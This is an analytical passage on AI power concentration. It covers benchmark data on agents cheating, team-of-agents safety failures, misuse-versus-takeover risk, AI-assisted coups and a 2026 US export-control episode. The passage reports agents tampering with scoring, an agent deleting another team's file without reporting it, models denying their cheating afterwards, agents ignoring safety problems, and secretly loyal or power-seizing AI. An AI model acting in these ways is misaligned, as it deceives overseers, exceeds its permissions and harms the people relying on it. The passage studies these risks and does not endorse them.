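Four studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence about how other AIs might behave. They bear on whether different models, or different copies of one model, tend to fail in the same way. None of them measured whether a model would side with people or with another AI in a conflict.

#### Cheating across companies

On 1 December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store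 of shared files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
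| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are an encouraging sign that companies may not all make the same mistakes. Similar training methods evidently don't produce equal amounts of cheating, and Google's models alone range from 8% to almost 63%. But correlated failure depends on whether models cheat in the same situations, which these averages don't show. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated independently, both would cheat in about 0.03% of cases. If Astra cheated only where Fable did too, the figure would be 0.8%, about 24 times as high, and Fable would be a poor choice to check Astra's work.

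Open-weight models spread AI power most widely, but according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers.

Cheating on a routine task is also very different from joining a takeover. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning sign for situations where more is at stake. Some evidence for this comes from research that Anthropic published in August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But an AI that cheats to please its user might still side with people in a conflict.

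In an earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tried to cheat on at least some cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The rate was 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Models from different companies can therefore share a weakness, even if some show it much more often than others.

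#### Teams of agents

Two studies of AI teams should worry people who hope that loyal copies will police disloyal ones. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. Some teams worked as consultants, proposing solutions to business problems, and others developed software. The teams were better at achieving the business goals but worse at following the standards of behaviour their developers had set. Agents with a narrow part of the job overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones.

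In November, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the same effect that makes people in a crowd less likely to call an ambulance. Agents in a team checked less often for safety problems that affected the whole project. When a problem did appear, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. More capable models didn't consistently do better. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

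Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. But the teams behaved as well as single agents when one agent was in charge of safety, or when a coordinator wrote down the safety requirements for everyone.

These agents failed together because each left the problem to the others, not because they were conspiring. Copies can therefore have correlated failures even if none of them has a bad goal. A million loyal copies might overlook a disloyal one for the same reason. The remedies take little effort, and a developer could start using them now. It is less clear how well they would work against an agent that was deliberately hiding something, because the failures in these studies came mostly from neglect.

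## If developers gain the power, are they the danger?

An AI that sides with people in a conflict has to side with particular people, because it takes its instructions from a company, a customer or a government. If the objection to a lone AGI is right, those companies and governments will already be much stronger when AGI arrives. An AGI that obeyed them would make them stronger still, and everyone else would have to worry about how they used it.

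### Obedience as a danger

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a trade-off between two catastrophes. A misaligned AGI might take control of the world for its own purposes. An AGI that reliably does what its controllers want wouldn't, but they might use it to take control themselves. Misuse on this scale requires a good deal of alignment, because the controllers could hardly carry out a long plan with an AGI that kept pursuing its own goals.

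An AGI strong enough to overpower humanity for its own purposes is also strong enough to do so for its owner's purposes.

A simple formula shows when better alignment reduces the total risk. Let *a* be the chance that the AGI obeys its controllers, *t* the chance that it takes over if it doesn't, and *m* the chance that its controllers use it to seize power if it does:

risk = (1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *m*

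If *t* is 50% and *m* is 10%, raising *a* from 50% to 90% cuts the risk from 30% to 14%, and 9 of those 14 percentage points come from people. If *m* were 60%, the same improvement would raise the risk from 55% to 59%. Nobody knows *t* or *m*, and *m* depends on who the controllers are and who can stop them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the trade-off does not follow from the definition of alignment, because it matters whose goals the AGI shares. An AGI that does whatever its operators want will do terrible things if they ask for them. But if it gave weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be nobody whose interests it disregarded, and so nobody for it to harm.

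It also matters whether the AGI's goals change when its controllers' goals do. With static alignment, the AGI keeps the goals its controllers have now, so controllers who later turned to tyranny would lose its help. But static alignment also preserves any mistake in the original goals. Many safety researchers therefore want AGI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it after training, but whoever can correct its goals can also replace them with worse ones.

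In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some influential alignment methods probably do make misuse easier, because the same methods can train a model towards good or bad goals. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on another model's feedback, acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". What someone can do with these methods depends on their access to the model:

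| Access | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Prompts that get around its refusals | Every user |
| Further training through the developer's service | Overwriting some of its safety training | Customers the developer allows |
| The model's weights | Changing its goals or internal signals directly | The developer, thieves, and everyone if the weights are public |

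Employees who can retrain an AGI can remove the refusals that stop customers from misusing it. The developer's staff, or a government that can coerce them, are therefore in the best position to misuse an AGI.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at only a few methods and called their conclusion speculative. Research that makes a model's good behaviour hard to undo may reduce misuse without giving anyone a new way to control the model. An AGI determined to resist misuse would probably succeed in most cases, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But its developer would have to want such an AGI, and customers may prefer one that obeys.

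### A coup with fewer people

A ruler normally needs soldiers, police, tax officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak recalls his earlier warning about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter". Those AI tax officials wouldn't leak documents, alert the public or resign if a government ordered them to go after its opponents. The same could apply to an AI that ran surveillance, planned military operations or controlled drones.

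How a seizure of power would work depends on who attempts it. A head of government already has legal authority over the army, so the main step is to replace people who might disobey with AI that won't. A company's managers lack that authority but control the model. They could keep the best version for themselves and use it for hacking, propaganda and strategy while everyone else had something weaker. They could also train the model to be secretly loyal to them while seeming law-abiding. If ministries, banks and the armed forces all ran that model, the managers would have agents inside each.

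Such a plot would still face practical limits. Until there are enough robots and automated weapons, the plotters would need people to guard buildings and make arrests. Other companies and agencies with good AI might also discover the plot. The plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power, and they couldn't ask many people to check its work without exposing themselves. If the AI were misaligned, they would have prepared the way for its takeover instead of their own.

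AI could also refuse to take part, as the KGB unit did. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail". An AI on a classified network sees little of the outside world, so it may not know that its task is part of a power grab. Armed forces want systems that follow predictable rules, and they will press for models that refuse less. Barak also doesn't want an AI to decide for itself when to leak state secrets.

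These arguments are stronger against AI that leaks secrets than against AI that refuses orders. A model needs a lot of context to judge whether a secret programme is illegitimate, but very little to refuse an order to attack its own country's parliament. Refusal can't be the only safeguard, though, because whoever holds the model's weights may be able to remove it.

Barak would rather use AI to monitor the people in power. A government could safely show an AI monitor many more classified files than a human inspector, because the AI's memory can be wiped afterwards. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing by giving the monitor too many documents to read. He thinks this could work because today's models usually fail in ways related to the task they were given, rather than by secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, so a model doing the work and a model checking it are unlikely to conspire. He admits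 this could change as models become more capable. A monitor with a secret loyalty would also be useless, so the inspectors would need a model that wasn't trained by the people they were inspecting.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government showed how much power a state can have over an AI company. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing.

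Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

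In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the letter.

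The government probably relied on a 2018 export law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. No other agencies formally reviewed the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress no such review was required.

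On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). His use of the word shows that a government may want an AI to serve its own interests, among others.

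OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but the government asked it to limit the release. OpenAI complied without an order and released the model only to a small group of partners. The government approved a broad launch in July.

The episode is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI companies will become too powerful to control. One letter made a leading developer switch off its best models the same day. But the company depended on American law, paying customers and foreign staff. A company with an AGI that could replace its staff and protect its computers might have less reason to obey.

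The order also did little to limit what Anthropic could do. As the company described it, the order applied to foreign nationals, so American employees could have kept using the models in-house. Anthropic still had the weights and the chips, and its customers lost the most. Such an order can make an AI more isolated by taking it away from everyone except its developer and the government's chosen partners. To restrain a company with a dangerous AGI, a government would need to control what the company did inside its own data centres.

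The government's power could also be dangerous. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that a president could secretly approve early access for one party's national committee before an election and deny it to the other's. He could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor's through. The Center is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that the "voluntary" programme was really a licensing system.

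Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether it did. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

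### The case for one project

People who mainly fear misaligned AI, or the theft of dangerous models, often want to merge Western AGI development into one well-guarded project. Its developers wouldn't have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of Western competitors. If the merger also lengthened the American lead over China, they could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing it.

Forethought agrees that one project would mean less racing between Western companies, but it thinks regulation could achieve some of the same effect. Competition also benefits safety, because rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The lead over China might not grow, since China could respond with a merger of its own. And if a government created the project to beat China, it would struggle to explain to voters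 why the project should pause.

The security argument for a single project is stronger. Suppose thieves have an independent 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of five projects. They then have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. A single project would be safer unless its own risk were more than four times as high as at each of the five. Its risk could be that high, because every spy agency would concentrate on the same target, and a very large project would have more employees and buildings to protect. Forethought considers the net effect unclear, but thinks one project would be more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which would try much harder.

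The main objection is that the same project would be ideal for a coup. It would have no Western competitor with similar AI, and fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty. It would probably also work closely with the government, merging two centres of power that might otherwise have restrained each other.

A single project could still spread its power, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the project or the government could reverse that policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling good models to survive.

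For these reasons, Forethought's best guess in 2025 was that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but Forethought was very uncertain and thought nobody should be confident of the opposite. The events of 2026 affect both sides of this comparison. Forethought expected that governments could regulate several competing projects, but the United States did so through private letters and an unpublished framework. A merged project would have been under the same government, with fewer independent companies to object.

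### The case for spreading it

Barak argued for wide access to AI in two essays from July 2026. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he recalls that in the 1960s many on the American left hated computers, which were huge machines they associated with the military. A group of hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could be liberating, and their movement led to the personal computer. Barak wants a similar future for AI, in which "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself.

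He admits that AI is moving the other way, towards larger data centres. Personal computers spread because small machines became good enough for most purposes. AI of a given level is also getting cheaper very quickly, but the best models still need the most computing power. Wide access to last year's AI is therefore much more likely than equal access to the best AI, and a one-year gap could matter a great deal during a fast takeoff.

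Barak would give strong models to the people who are supposed to restrain the powerful. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check a government that uses it to act quickly. He wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have good models too. He wrote *All Watched Over* after a discussion with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and companies that sell AI benefit from wide access. He says the views are his own.

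A world with many AIs has other advantages that people may underrate. AIs of unrelated designs can check each other's claims, and outside users find problems that a developer's own tests miss. If two superintelligences came into conflict, people might be too weak to defeat either one but still strong enough to decide which won.

People's ambitions are also restrained by others of similar strength. Most people wouldn't make good dictators, but in ordinary life they need the cooperation of others who can refuse, which gives them a reason to behave decently. A leader with an obedient AGI could stop caring what anyone else thought. Even if that leader were kind, everyone else would depend on the kindness continuing.

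The strongest objection to spreading AI is that some capabilities are too dangerous for everyone to have. If one user in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a service with a billion users would have a hundred such users.

Barak, like Buterin, expects AI to help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers in the long run, partly because even a small hospital could have a security team that works day and night. He acknowledged that attackers might adopt AI sooner, and they seem to have done so later that year. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he thinks restricting what models will answer could allow time for vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and screening of DNA orders.

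Restricting only the leading models may not delay the spread of a capability for long, because open-weight models were only months behind the best commercial ones in 2026. Building up defences against a new disease would probably take longer.

Barak also argues that monitoring can deter people who aren't deterred by refusals. A North Korean intelligence officer may try an American model if the worst it can do is refuse, but not if using it could expose the whole operation. Monitoring works only while the model runs on its developer's computers, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without anyone watching.

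Competition can also make AI less safe. Every developer might prefer that they all move more slowly and carefully, yet any developer that slowed down alone would lose customers or military advantage. For the same reason, people might hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer controlled much. AI assistants might make agreements easier to negotiate and check, but it is hard to know whether they would do so before the race did harm.

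### Between the two

Restricting AI can produce the situation it is meant to prevent. If AGI goes badly, Barak expects a combination of failures more than a single disaster. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and limits new models to the companies' own research and to national security. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. The strongest AIs in this story end up almost alone because frightened governments hid them, and neither side can tell how far ahead the other is.

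Choosing between one project and several also doesn't determine who may use the AI or give it orders. Several companies could all serve one government, or a single project could sell access to everyone. Policies on access and authority can therefore help however many projects there are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend independent risk assessments, clear legal liability and customer identity checks, because such rules can reduce misuse without making a takeover by misaligned AI more likely.

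While complying with the June order, Anthropic said that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. A law with these safeguards would make it harder for a president to use safety as a pretext.

Inspections that covered only public releases would still miss the greatest danger, because a company or government planning to seize power would use its best model privately. To find a secret loyalty in such a model, independent inspectors would need access to its weights and training records, even if nobody outside the organization had ever used it.
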